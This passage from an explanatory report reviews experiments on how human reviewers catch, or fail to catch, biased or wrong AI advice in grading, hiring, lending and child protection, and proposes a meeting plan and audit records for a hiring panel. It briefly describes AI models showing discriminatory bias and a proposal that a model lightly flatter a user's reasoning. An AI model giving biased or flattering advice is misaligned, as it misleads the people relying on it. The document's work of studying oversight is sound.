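| | Suggested mark from a colleague | Suggested mark from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought the marks came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is 22% of the gap under the colleague's label. That estimate adjusts for differences between teachers, such as their subject, county and experience. Without that adjustment, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%.

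For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. The estimate was −0.11 points, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.41, so the data don't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. The paper reports a significant difference between the two versions when they were analysed together, but the wide interval for lenient marks leaves the size of that difference very uncertain.

The table shows that an AI's lenient errors survive review more often than its harsh ones. Under either label, teachers ended up closer to the fair mark when the suggestion was too harsh. They leaned towards generosity, but a little less so when the suggestion was labelled as an AI's. If an AI system made both errors equally often, and few teachers went past the fair mark, the reviewed marks would be about 0.1 points too high on average. If the same suggestions were labelled as a colleague's, the marks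 would be nearly 0.3 points too high.

The remaining error is more worrying than the effect of the label. The checklist all but gave teachers the answer, yet they removed only about half of the harsh error and less than 40% of the lenient one. Some may have had reasons to depart from the checklist, such as giving credit for effort, but the result for harsh marks held when the researchers moved the fair mark a point in either direction. A hiring panel has no checklist showing which parts of an application are right.

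The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. An employer might well choose such people to oversee an AI system. But the intervals for some groups overlapped, so the experiment doesn't establish, for example, that younger teachers are worse reviewers than older ones.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI seem competent. In their analysis, the teachers' ratings of the marker's ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks, and ratings of its responsibility for 47%. These shares total more than 100%, so they must overlap. A bigger problem for this explanation is that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. They also gave these ratings after marking, when a teacher who had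 left the mark of 5 unchanged had a reason to call its source competent. Megalokonomou told Dolan for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026) that distrust had not made the teachers more vigilant. The experiment does support this claim, so an employer can't judge its reviewers by asking how sceptical they are.

### The European Commission's experiment

The Greek experiment had no group without advice, and its errors were unrelated to who the student was. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre addressed both limitations in an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The professionals received discriminatory advice, fair advice or no advice when choosing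 between applicants.

The applicants were 528 members of the public in the same two countries. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, a task that stood in for job performance. They also received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The discriminatory model, which the paper calls "generic", used gender and nationality, and the fair one did not.

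Both advisers were random forests, conventional prediction models that combine many decision trees, and neither was generative. They gave each applicant an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic, but no written argument, and reviewers could not ask them questions. A chatbot might therefore influence reviewers more or less than these advisers did.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score, and picked one from each pair. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the discriminatory model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told the others that relying on the fair model would not. Users of a commercial product would seldom get such a warning.

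| | No advice | Fair model | Discriminatory model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 460 | 474 | 477 |
| Gender they favoured | Women | Neither | Men |
| Nationality they favoured | German | German | German |
| Average repaid by chosen borrowers | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Average if they had followed the model | | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums solved by chosen workers | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums if they had followed the model | | 61.2 | 64.8 |

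The professionals followed both models to the same small degree. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, roughly a tenth of the way from an even split (50%) to always following the model (100%). They also rated the two models as equally fair, according to the longer account in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

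This small influence was still enough to reverse the gender bias. The professionals favoured women without advice, showed no gender gap with the fair model, and favoured men with the discriminatory one. Fair advice did not reduce the bias in favour of Germans.

The reviewers therefore passed on some of the discriminatory model's bias and showed a bias of their own when advised by the fair model. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results show that oversight was not enough. But the discriminatory model strongly favoured men, and reviewers followed it so loosely that they must have reduced that preference considerably compared with letting the model decide. They followed the fair model just as loosely, which suggests that they gave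 little weight to advice in general rather than identifying what was wrong with it.

Participants' own preferences mattered in all three groups. Before the experiment, only 17% called an applicant's gender irrelevant, and 10% said the same of nationality. Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. People who said they preferred a certain kind of applicant chose that kind more often, and this link was equally strong with fair advice, discriminatory advice or no advice. The researchers found no sign that people used a fair model's advice as a baseline and adjusted it more precisely towards their prejudices, as they had feared.

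Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The low adherence fits that reading, but nobody in this experiment had a human adviser, so the professionals might have ignored a person's advice just as often. Gaudeul and colleagues also say that people followed the discriminatory model more often when it shared their preferences. This would happen even if people never looked at the model, because someone who always picks men will often agree with a model that favours men. People's preferences were equally strong with and without advice, which suggests that much of the agreement arose this way.

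The performance figures help explain why the reviewers corrected so little. Without advice, the professionals chose no better than chance. They saw only the same six characteristics as the discriminatory model, so they had no basis for telling a bad recommendation from a good one. Following a model would have earned most of them more, though perhaps not as much as the table implies, because the researchers had no separate set of applicants to test their models on.

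The 13 professionals who were interviewed saw it as their job to represent their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. This suggests another obstacle, since a reviewer with that attitude may recognise a bias and let it stand because she thinks the organisation wants it.

### When reviewers did correct errors

Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a prediction tool that scored each case from 1 to 20 for risk, but a technical fault made many of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined 10,946 cases from the months that followed. The displayed score was too low in 53% of them and too high in 24%, though often by only a little.

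Staff took the tool into account but did not follow it blindly. After it arrived, they investigated 77% of the cases in its highest-risk group, up from 65%, and fewer of the rest. The fault often removed a warning that should have appeared on the highest-risk cases, but staff investigated these cases at about the same rate whether or not they saw the warning.

When the score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times those for comparable cases with a correct score. The odds that those investigations led to services or a reopened case were about 2.8 times as high. Staff evidently detected real risk that the screen didn't show.

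The fault did not affect cases at random, so this was not a clean experiment. Cases scored too low may have been more serious in ways that even a correct score would have missed. Staff may also have resisted some errors easily because they gave those scores little weight anyway. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. An error that moves a case from 9 to 11 does no harm if nobody acts on either score.

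The staff had several advantages over the Commission's professionals. They had heard the call, and they had the access and time to check the county's records, which were still correct when the score was wrong. Many had done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a case without it. The study can't show which of these advantages mattered most, because all the staff worked under the same arrangements.

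Staff also had the authority to depart from the score, but they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate when the tool predicted the highest risk that a child would have to leave home. The fault mistakenly applied this requirement to 41 cases. Staff seemed more likely to investigate these cases than similar ones without the requirement, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to further action. With only 41 cases, this is weak evidence, but it makes sense that people correct fewer errors when they have to ask permission first.

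The tool would have produced a larger racial gap without staff review. If the county had automatically investigated the highest-scoring cases, it would have investigated 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 points. With staff deciding, the figures were 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points, which was also the gap before the county adopted the tool. Staff narrowed the gap by considering other facts in every case, not by overriding the tool more readily for one group. A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, because the right size depends on how the risk to children differs between the groups, and investigation rates don't measure that.

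Recruiters may be able to do something similar. At Jobindex, a Danish job portal, an AI system recommends candidates from a database of CVs, and recruiters decide whom to contact. The system matches the text of CVs to job adverts and does not generate text. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* analysed 58,765 jobs, using a ratio that equals 1 when qualified men and women have the same chance of selection. The AI's lists scored at most 0.699. After recruiters had reviewed the recommendations, their selections scored 0.791, which is closer to equal but still below 1.

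The recruiters could not see names, photographs or gender, so they can't have set out to balance the lists. They presumably judged the CVs differently from the AI, which made the lists less biased. They could also search the whole database for people the AI had missed, which the head of department can't do with a shortlist of six. But the recruiters chose which jobs to use the recommendations for, and the figure for the AI included lists they had skipped. Some of the improvement may therefore come from differences in the kinds of job.

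Outside information seems to be the most important of these advantages. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists an AI's predictions, background information about the patient, or both. The background information improved their performance, but the predictions on average did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. A head of department could make the second mistake if the panel based its opinion on the model's ranking and she counted the two as separate endorsements.

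An explanation from the model is a poor substitute for outside information. In an experiment with 257 medical students, Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, found that explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the net effect is

4.3*p* − 4.6(1 − *p*)

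which is positive whenever *p* is above about 52%. Explanations would therefore improve overall accuracy with most usable systems, while making it harder to catch the errors that the review is there to catch. The paragraphs that an adviser model writes about each candidate are explanations of this kind. The county's tool gave its staff no reasons at all. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that a display of the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged staff from opening the original records.

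Time matters partly because correcting an error is more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had taken from company reports. They corrected the AI less often when a correction took extra effort. In the hiring example, the head of department can approve the panel's choice with a signature, but to overturn it she has to read applications, write a justification and perhaps upset five colleagues. This makes the model's recommendation more likely to stand whether it is right or wrong, so a test in which reviewers can change a score with one click will probably overstate how often she would overturn the panel's choice.

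There is less evidence on feedback. The professionals in the Commission's experiment complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. Practice alone may not be enough. The Parliament Magazine's article describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. None of the studies that found successful correction compared reviewers who had feedback with reviewers who didn't.

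Ordinary feedback in hiring could even make matters worse. If the model scores a weak engineer too highly and he gets the job, the head of department will discover the mistake within a year or two. If it scores a strong engineer too low, he goes to work somewhere else and she never finds out. She therefore learns to distrust high scores but learns nothing about low ones, which could produce the same one-sided correction as in the invented example. Planted errors avoid this problem because the auditor can show her afterwards what she missed in both directions.

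## Arranging the advice and the meeting to limit bias

The head of department sees the decision last and has little information with which to correct it. The panel can do more by changing what it gives the model, when members read the advice and how they discuss it. Researchers have tested only some of these measures on whole groups. They have tested others on individuals or only on models, and a better answer from a model doesn't guarantee a better decision by a committee.

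### Hiding details and stating criteria

Masking means removing details that should not affect the decision, such as names, photographs and dates of birth, before anyone asks the model for advice. It has to be thorough. In Rozado's tests, the models' preference for women fell only slightly when the gender field was deleted but the names remained.

Other parts of an application, such as membership of a women's engineering society, can still reveal the applicant's gender. The personnel officer can check by asking the model to guess the gender of each masked applicant. If there are equal numbers of men and women and the model is right about half the time, the masking has worked. If it is right 80% of the time, the model could still treat men and women differently.

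The panel should read masked applications too, because the professionals in the European Commission's experiment favoured Germans even when the model advising them ignored nationality. The officer could also delete the opening summary from every CV, since Xu and colleagues found that models preferred AI-written text there, though AI-polished writing would remain elsewhere in the application.

Masking takes little effort, but it can remove useful information. A head of department may know that an engineer spent two years on a confidential project, but can't use that to explain a gap in an anonymous CV. The officer also has to keep the names to check whether the panel has met the employer's rule about interviewing at least one woman. Masking ends once the panel meets the candidates at interview.

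Stating the criteria addresses biases that masking can't. The model that scored freelancers for Malt took points off those who charged less than the budget. A client could have ruled this out in one sentence. The hiring panel could tell its model that a career break or a background in motor racing counts neither for nor against an applicant, and ask about merit and attitude separately.

Such instructions have been tested only on models, with mixed results. They reduced racial bias in mortgage advice, but editing the company description in a hiring prompt did not remove a bias in favour of women. The panel therefore has to repeat its matched-pair test with the new prompt. It also has to agree on its criteria first, which may take longer than writing them down.

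### Recording judgements before the advice

A member who scores an engineer before seeing the model's score has something to compare it with. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) lists deciding first among "cognitive forcing" methods, which make people think before they accept a machine's suggestion, and reports that such methods reduce reliance on AI. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) cites similar findings that AI advice works better when people ask for it or have already decided. This research concerns individuals rather than groups. A drawback is that people who rely less on AI also take less from its good advice.

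The form should let members answer "I can't tell". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 853 people in which automatically showing AI advice reduced such answers by 33 percentage points and accuracy by 20. When accuracy had stakes attached, the advice still reduced accuracy by about 13 points, and it reduced "I don't know" answers by almost as much as before. The loss of accuracy must depend on how often the advice was wrong, so it would not apply to a better adviser. But if all the members feel sure after reading the shortlist, the panel has lost a sign that it needs more information.

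AI advice can still sway people who have already written down their own judgement. In *More Isn't Always Better*, participants recorded an answer and their confidence in it before seeing any advice. When three AI advisers then unanimously contradicted them about a stranger's income, they switched 84% of the time. *What's the Difference?* (2026) also describes an experiment in which a partner's agreement raised people's confidence more than disagreement lowered it. A member who shares the model's bias will therefore become more confident in her biased judgement, even if she scored the candidates before seeing the advice.

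The panel could guard against this by counting each member's first and final scores equally. A bias that moves the final scores by 4 points would then move the result by only 2, though useful facts from the advice would also count for half as much. Members should give both scores privately, because Venerina and colleagues found that people facing a unanimous group often answer differently aloud than in writing. The evidence for using an implicit association test before the meeting is much weaker.

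### Reasons, uncertainty and the case against

A model's reasons let members check its claims against the application. If the paragraph credits the applicant with ten years of turbine design and the CV lists four, someone can notice. But bad reasons can be as fluent as good ones, and in Khanna and colleagues' study, explanations made medical students less accurate when the AI was wrong. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) cites research in which incorrect AI explanations often convinced people even more than correct ones. The panel should therefore ask for reasons that point to a line in the application, and assign someone to look up those lines.

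Showing how much the model's scores vary helps keep a ranking from seeming more precise than it is. Suppose that, over ten runs, the model scores the sixth applicant between 77 and 85 and the seventh between 76 and 84. The panel has no good reason to interview one and not the other. But the range reflects only random error, so a narrow range may make a biased score look more trustworthy.

A panel can ask the model for the case against its shortlist, meaning the best reasons to reject each applicant on it and to interview some who aren't. This partly corrects for models that tend to answer "no" however the question is worded, because the panel sees both arguments, though members then have twice as much to read. It fails if the model writes a stronger case against applicants from some groups than others, which an auditor can test for with matched pairs.

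### Consulting several models

A second model could expose a mistake by the first, and *More Isn't Always Better* tested how people use advice from several models. In the main experiment, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions about strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether people would want a second date. They had one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was a simple prediction model that was right in exactly 70% of cases, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations.

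On the income task, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one. Three advisers also helped on the dating task, but the number of advisers made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

The advisers' disagreements mattered more than their number. The table shows what people with three advisers did when their own first answer on the income task differed from the majority of the advisers:

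| | All three advisers agreed | One adviser dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their own answer when it was right | 21% | 60% |
| Switched when the advisers were right | 90% | 46% |
| Right in the end | 57% | 51% |

People were more willing to trust themselves when an adviser dissented. They kept more of their right answers but also more of their wrong ones, and their accuracy in these disagreements was slightly lower. The researchers didn't assign the dissent at random, so the cases on which the advisers disagreed may have been harder. When five advisers split three to two, advice brought no significant improvement on any task.

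A hiring panel would probably gain less from a second model than these people did from extra advisers. The researchers picked advisers whose predictions varied, while commercial models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *What's the Difference?* adds that people gain confidence from opinions that agree, even when they are redundant. Two models that rate the same engineer highly may persuade the panel more than one would, while adding little information. The panel should check that the models make different errors before paying for both, and should see their scores separately instead of as a blended ranking.

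### Two biased advisers or one that seems neutral

Some researchers have proposed deliberately choosing models that disagree. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from politically different versions of GPT-4o. People with a partisan assistant performed better, engaged more with the task and showed less bias in their evaluations than people with a neutral one. The benefits were larger when participants encountered views opposed to their own.

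The proposed explanation is that a neutral assistant may encourage automation bias by giving people little to argue with. However, participants didn't recognise the benefit of partisan assistants, giving them too little credit and neutral ones too much. This mismatch between perception and performance disappeared when people had two assistants with biases on either side of their own views.

That result is a reason not to judge an adviser by how neutral it seems, but it doesn't yet justify giving a committee two partisan advisers. The participants worked individually, and they were evaluating information, which differs from dividing a budget. Fisher and colleagues' partisan models did change people's budgets, but nobody could say that the new budgets were better.

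Opposing biases also cancel only if people are equally open to both. In the invented test of the transfer ratio, people absorbed 0.7 of a bias towards group A but only 0.2 of an equal bias towards group B. Suppose they see both advisers, each with a bias of 30 percentage points, and absorb half as much from each as they would from that adviser alone. Their choices then move

(0.7 × 30 − 0.2 × 30) / 2 = 7.5 points

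towards A. A single adviser that seems neutral but leans 7.5 points towards A would move them by about 5. The two openly biased advisers would do more harm here, although they look balanced.

Telling people about a bias could reduce its influence, but the warning also discredits good advice. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party made ChatGPT less persuasive. Because ChatGPT was arguing against the misconception, the warning helped preserve it.

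A hiring panel could have one model write the case for the first-ranked engineer and another write the case for the second, both using the full applications. This could provide some of the benefit of disagreement without using one model that favours men and another that favours women. Members would know that each case was one-sided and could check its claims against the applications.

### When members' own biases can help

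Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. De Jong and colleagues argue that a group can use this tendency, although it is usually considered a fault. They draw on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's 2011 theory that people developed reasoning mainly to persuade others and to judge others' arguments.

On this account, a panel member who wants the motor-racing engineer will search hard for evidence in his favour, and a colleague who prefers someone else will search just as hard on the other side. Together they find more evidence than would two impartial members who each gave every candidate a little attention. Each then attacks the weak points in the other's case, since people criticise others' arguments more readily than their own. The argument holds only if members really disagree, want to find the best engineer more than they want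 to win, and examine one another's claims.

de Jong and colleagues propose three steps before a meeting. Members first form their own views without a model. A model then helps each of them put the argument clearly and find support for it, and finally raises likely objections so that they can prepare. The researchers would leave the challenge in the meeting itself to people, because a model has no beliefs or stake in the outcome, and because its apparent authority may lead members to defer to it.

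Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole, but the experiments on hidden profiles are consistent with the first condition. Facilitation helped groups in the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, where members started with different favourites, but not in the one by Alsobay and colleagues, where members started with the same favourite. There is therefore little reason to expect the sequence to help five people who have formed their views by reading the same shortlist.

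The second step seems the riskiest. De Jong and colleagues suggest that the model lightly flatter the member's reasoning so that she is more willing to defend it. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people ended up further apart when a chatbot agreed with them more than it usually does. A model that polishes everyone's argument may also hide gaps that colleagues would otherwise notice.

### A devil's advocate in the meeting

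A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view so that the group has to defend it. The simplest approach is to assign the role to a member. But *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that the role strains relations with colleagues, and that people argue weakly for positions they don't hold. The private scores partly solve this, because the chair can ask someone who scored the favourite low to make the case against her, provided that person is willing to speak.

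A language model can play devil's advocate without putting friendships at risk. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of one in groups that also had a biased AI adviser. The 350 participants worked in 120 groups of three, a few of which lost a member, and predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The adviser was a conventional prediction model that the researchers had trained on data that excluded Black defendants with few previous offences. In the cases used in the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others.

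Members predicted individually, saw the adviser's prediction, discussed the case and then voted. Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, GPT-3.5 played that role, arguing against either the adviser or the group's initial majority. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout, replying when someone gave a reason for the position it opposed.

Of the four kinds of advocate, only the one that argued with the adviser throughout the discussion significantly raised accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations (95% interval 0.002 to 0.269). If groups were right about 60% of the time, one standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49, so the gain was about 7 percentage points, with an interval from almost zero to 13. Because four kinds were tested, a result this close to the significance threshold could easily be chance. The two advocates that argued against the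 majority had no significant effect.

The improvement came mainly on cases like those in the adviser's training data. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that a devil's advocate corrects an adviser's bias, even though the researchers had built in a bias for it to correct. Members of the most accurate groups also rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so a panel that judged the advocate by a survey might drop the only version that worked.

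Córdova and colleagues got better results with a facilitator that sometimes played devil's advocate, but it also summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members, so how much the challenges contributed is unknown. Groups with a facilitator sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate, which would be surprising if the challenges had mainly prolonged disagreement.

### The effect on a junior member

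A panel often includes someone who depends on the others for a reference or a promotion. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied this kind of dependence in 24 groups of four in South Korea. The groups used text chat to choose a team leader and a contractor. Each group had three "seniors", whose instructions favoured a safe choice, and one "junior", whose instructions favoured a bold one. Everyone believed that the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus.

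Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the majority after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. The juniors' average ratings, from the paper and its earlier draft, *Voice for the Voiceless*, were:

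| Juniors' ratings (1 to 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relayed the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Felt they had influence | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfied with the decision | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |

Juniors were more satisfied when the AI argued against the majority, apparently because they were no longer alone in objecting. They didn't feel significantly safer or more influential. The private channel, which the researchers designed to protect them, made them feel less safe. They watched the seniors ignore their arguments and no longer got credit for making them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

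Each version of the AI was tested with only 12 juniors, so the averages are rough. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar benefits from AI counterarguments in 12 groups. The two papers seem to share some participants, so the second shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the first.

The groups rarely chose what the juniors preferred. According to *Voice for the Voiceless*, the seniors' preferred option won in 79.2% of groups on one task and 83.3% on the other, while the juniors' won in about 12% of groups on the first task and none on the second. That may be fair, since the juniors were outnumbered three to one and neither option was objectively right. But it means a devil's advocate can make a dissenting member happier with the process without giving the group much reason to reconsider.

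Timing may be part of the problem. The AI in this experiment spoke after every eight messages, and one senior complained that it had interrupted when the discussion was nearly over. Córdova and colleagues' facilitator was more likely to raise an objection when members had agreed quickly without considering an alternative. A hiring panel could have its model do the same. It should also avoid having the model support the majority, since de Jong and colleagues report that it then takes fewer people to pressure someone into conforming.

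### Keeping the summary from becoming the agenda

If the model's summary opens the meeting, it determines which candidates and facts the panel discusses first. In Google DeepMind's charity experiment, both facilitators shifted money between charities, perhaps by repeating some members' proposals more often than others'. But banning summaries altogether would also remove some benefits. Summaries were part of the package that helped Córdova and colleagues' groups, and members with private facilitators repeated already-shared facts about half as often, after adjusting for the amount of discussion.

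A sensible compromise is to let the model summarise facts but not proposals, and only after every member has spoken. A summary such as "Two people mentioned her turbine patent, and nobody has mentioned her references" helps the panel see what it has missed. But if the model says "The group seems to be leaning towards Candidate 2", it may push members towards that candidate. The chair should set the order of discussion from the members' own scores and check any figure the model repeats. This slows the meeting and depends on the chair not having a favourite. The experiments on groups show the problem, but none has tested this remedy.

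### A meeting plan for the hiring panel

The panel's most serious risk is that the model leaves out a strong engineer, because members who discuss only the shortlist will not consider her. The five members can divide the 120 masked applications, so that each reads 24 without the model's advice and nominates the best one. At ten minutes per application, this takes each member four hours. The five nominees and the model's six make at most 11 finalists. Members will also have read different applications, so each will bring information to the meeting that the others lack.

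| Step | Bias it addresses | Evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The panel agrees its criteria and tells the model what should not count. | Preference for the usual career path | Models |
| 2. The personnel officer masks every application and deletes the opening summaries. | Unequal treatment, and preference for AI-written text | Models and individuals |
| 3. The model scores each application separately, several times, and reports the range. | Order effects and rankings that exaggerate small differences | Models |
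| 4. Each member reads 24 applications without advice and nominates one. | Errors of omission | Reasoning only |
| 5. Everyone reads and privately scores the finalists before seeing the model's scores or paragraphs. | Anchoring and automation bias | Individuals |
| 6. The model writes equally long cases for and against each finalist, citing lines in the application. | One-sided advice and a tendency to answer "no" | Groups, for written criticisms, with no clear gain |
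| 7. The chair starts with the finalist whose private scores differ most. | Pressure to agree | Reasoning only |
| 8. If the panel agrees quickly, a model argues against the original ranking. | Shared error | Groups, with a small and uncertain gain |
| 9. The model summarises facts only, after everyone has spoken. | Steering | Groups, for the problem but not the remedy |
| 10. Members score privately again, and the head of department receives both sets of scores. | Conformity, and advice that changed minds without a stated reason | Individuals |

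If a panel can't spare four hours per member, each member could read ten different applications chosen at random from the 114 that the model left out. Together they would read 50, so if the model missed a strong engineer, there would be a 44% chance that a panel member read that engineer's application. The model's part in the meeting, steps 8 and 9, is the easiest to drop.

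## Checking decisions after adoption and meeting legal duties

A panel that follows the meeting plan still doesn't know whether the plan works. Vendors update their models, new members join the panel and the mix of applicants changes, so the results of an earlier test may not apply to later appointments. The employer has to keep checking real decisions, which it can do only if it has recorded how the panel reached them.

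### What to record

The personnel officer should keep a record for every applicant, including the 114 whom the model left off the shortlist.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Members' private scores before the advice | Estimating what the panel would have preferred without the model |
| The full request, the exact model version and the output | Repeating the request later, and noticing an update |
| Members' private scores afterwards, and the panel's decision | Measuring how far the panel moved |
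| Each override, who made it and why | Finding corrections that mostly go one way |
| Interview scores, first-year reviews and departures | Comparing the advice with results |

If a form has people explain their decision only when they override the model, accepting its advice becomes the easier choice. A better form has them write a one-sentence reason whether they accept the advice or override it.

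*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch report from the EU's data protection supervisor, suggests recording reviewers' own decisions before they see the system's, so that an auditor can detect automation bias. It cites an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases.

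How often reviewers agree with a model doesn't show whether they review well. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and reviewers agree with it in 95. Their five overrides could raise the number of right decisions to 95 if they all correct mistakes, or lower it to 85 if they all replace right answers with wrong ones. Recording reviewers' judgements before they see the model's answer shows whether a reviewer who agrees with it had already reached the same answer or changed her mind to match.

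The same records help separate the model's bias from the panel's. Suppose that, after adjustment for qualifications, members' first scores favour men by 1 point, the model's scores by 5 and members' final scores by 4. The panel started with a small bias and probably adopted most of the model's. If members' first and final scores both favour men by 4 points and the model's scores favour neither sex, the bias is the panel's.

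The shift from 1 point to 4 could still come from facts in the advice rather than from its bias. To test this, the officer can pick two finalists at random in each round and withhold the model's scores and paragraphs on them until members have given their final scores. If final scores favour men only where members saw the advice, the model is the likely cause. A small employer would need several years for this test, because ten rounds provide only 20 such finalists.

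### Comparing selection rates

Suppose the employer fills ten posts in a year, with 120 applicants for each. For each post, the model recommends six applicants, and the panel replaces some of them with its own choices before interviewing six.

| | Men (800 applied) | Women (400 applied) | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommended | 45 (5.6%) | 15 (3.8%) | 0.67 |
| Panel interviewed | 42 (5.3%) | 18 (4.5%) | 0.86 |
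| Panel appointed | 8 (1.0%) | 2 (0.5%) | 0.50 |

The last column shows the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection practice disproportionately harms that group. Here the model's recommendations and the appointments fail the test, and the interviews pass.

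These numbers are too small to support that conclusion. If one more woman and one fewer man had got a job, the ratio for appointments would have been 0.86 instead of 0.50. An employer that drew its ten appointees at random from the 1,200 applicants would fail the test about 30% of the time. For the 60 interviews, the chance of failing by luck is about 24%. The 95% interval for the model's ratio of 0.67 runs from 0.38 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with a severe bias against women or a slight one in their favour. The federal guidelines make an exception for differences that are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant.

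Large employers have the opposite problem. With 200,000 applicants, a ratio of 0.85 is very unlikely to be due to chance, yet it passes. Employers should therefore report the number of people and the confidence interval along with the ratio.

Selection rates also can't show whether anyone treated equal applicants equally. In the example, the panel dropped five men and two women from the model's list and added two men and five women. It may have corrected a bias in the model or followed its own preference. If a matched-pair test shows that the model marks women down, correction is the more likely explanation. If the test shows no bias, the men may have had stronger applications on average, or the criteria may have favoured them.

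### How a small bias builds up

Several small disadvantages in a row can add up to a large one. Suppose women pass the shortlist at 83% of the men's rate, then the interview at 83%, then their first promotion at 83%. Every stage passes the four-fifths test, but women reach the end at

0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83 = 57%

of the men's rate. An employer that audits each stage separately would miss this, so it should also calculate the ratio from application to promotion.

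Bias can also grow when past decisions influence new advice. Most employers don't train their own model, but a personnel officer may paste descriptions of successful past appointees into the request. Suppose the panel favours men by *h* points on its own, the model multiplies whatever bias it finds in past decisions by *a*, and the transfer ratio is *T*. The bias in round *t* + 1 is then

b_(t+1) = *h* + *aT* × b_t

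With *h* = 2, *a* = 1 and *T* = 0.7, the bias rises from 2 points to 3.4, then 4.4, then 5.1, and levels off at

*h* / (1 − *aT*) = 2 / 0.3 = 6.7 points

If the AI model exaggerates past bias by a fifth (*a* = 1.2), the limit is 12.5 points. If *aT* reaches 1, the bias has no limit in this simple calculation, although in practice it would stop growing once the panel rejected every woman. Leaving past appointees out of the request stops past bias from feeding into new advice in this way.

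Laboratory research supports both halves of the loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, an AI trained on slightly biased human judgements exaggerated the bias, and people who used the AI became more biased themselves. It is unknown how far a committee would drift over years.

### Models that mark down people who doubt AI

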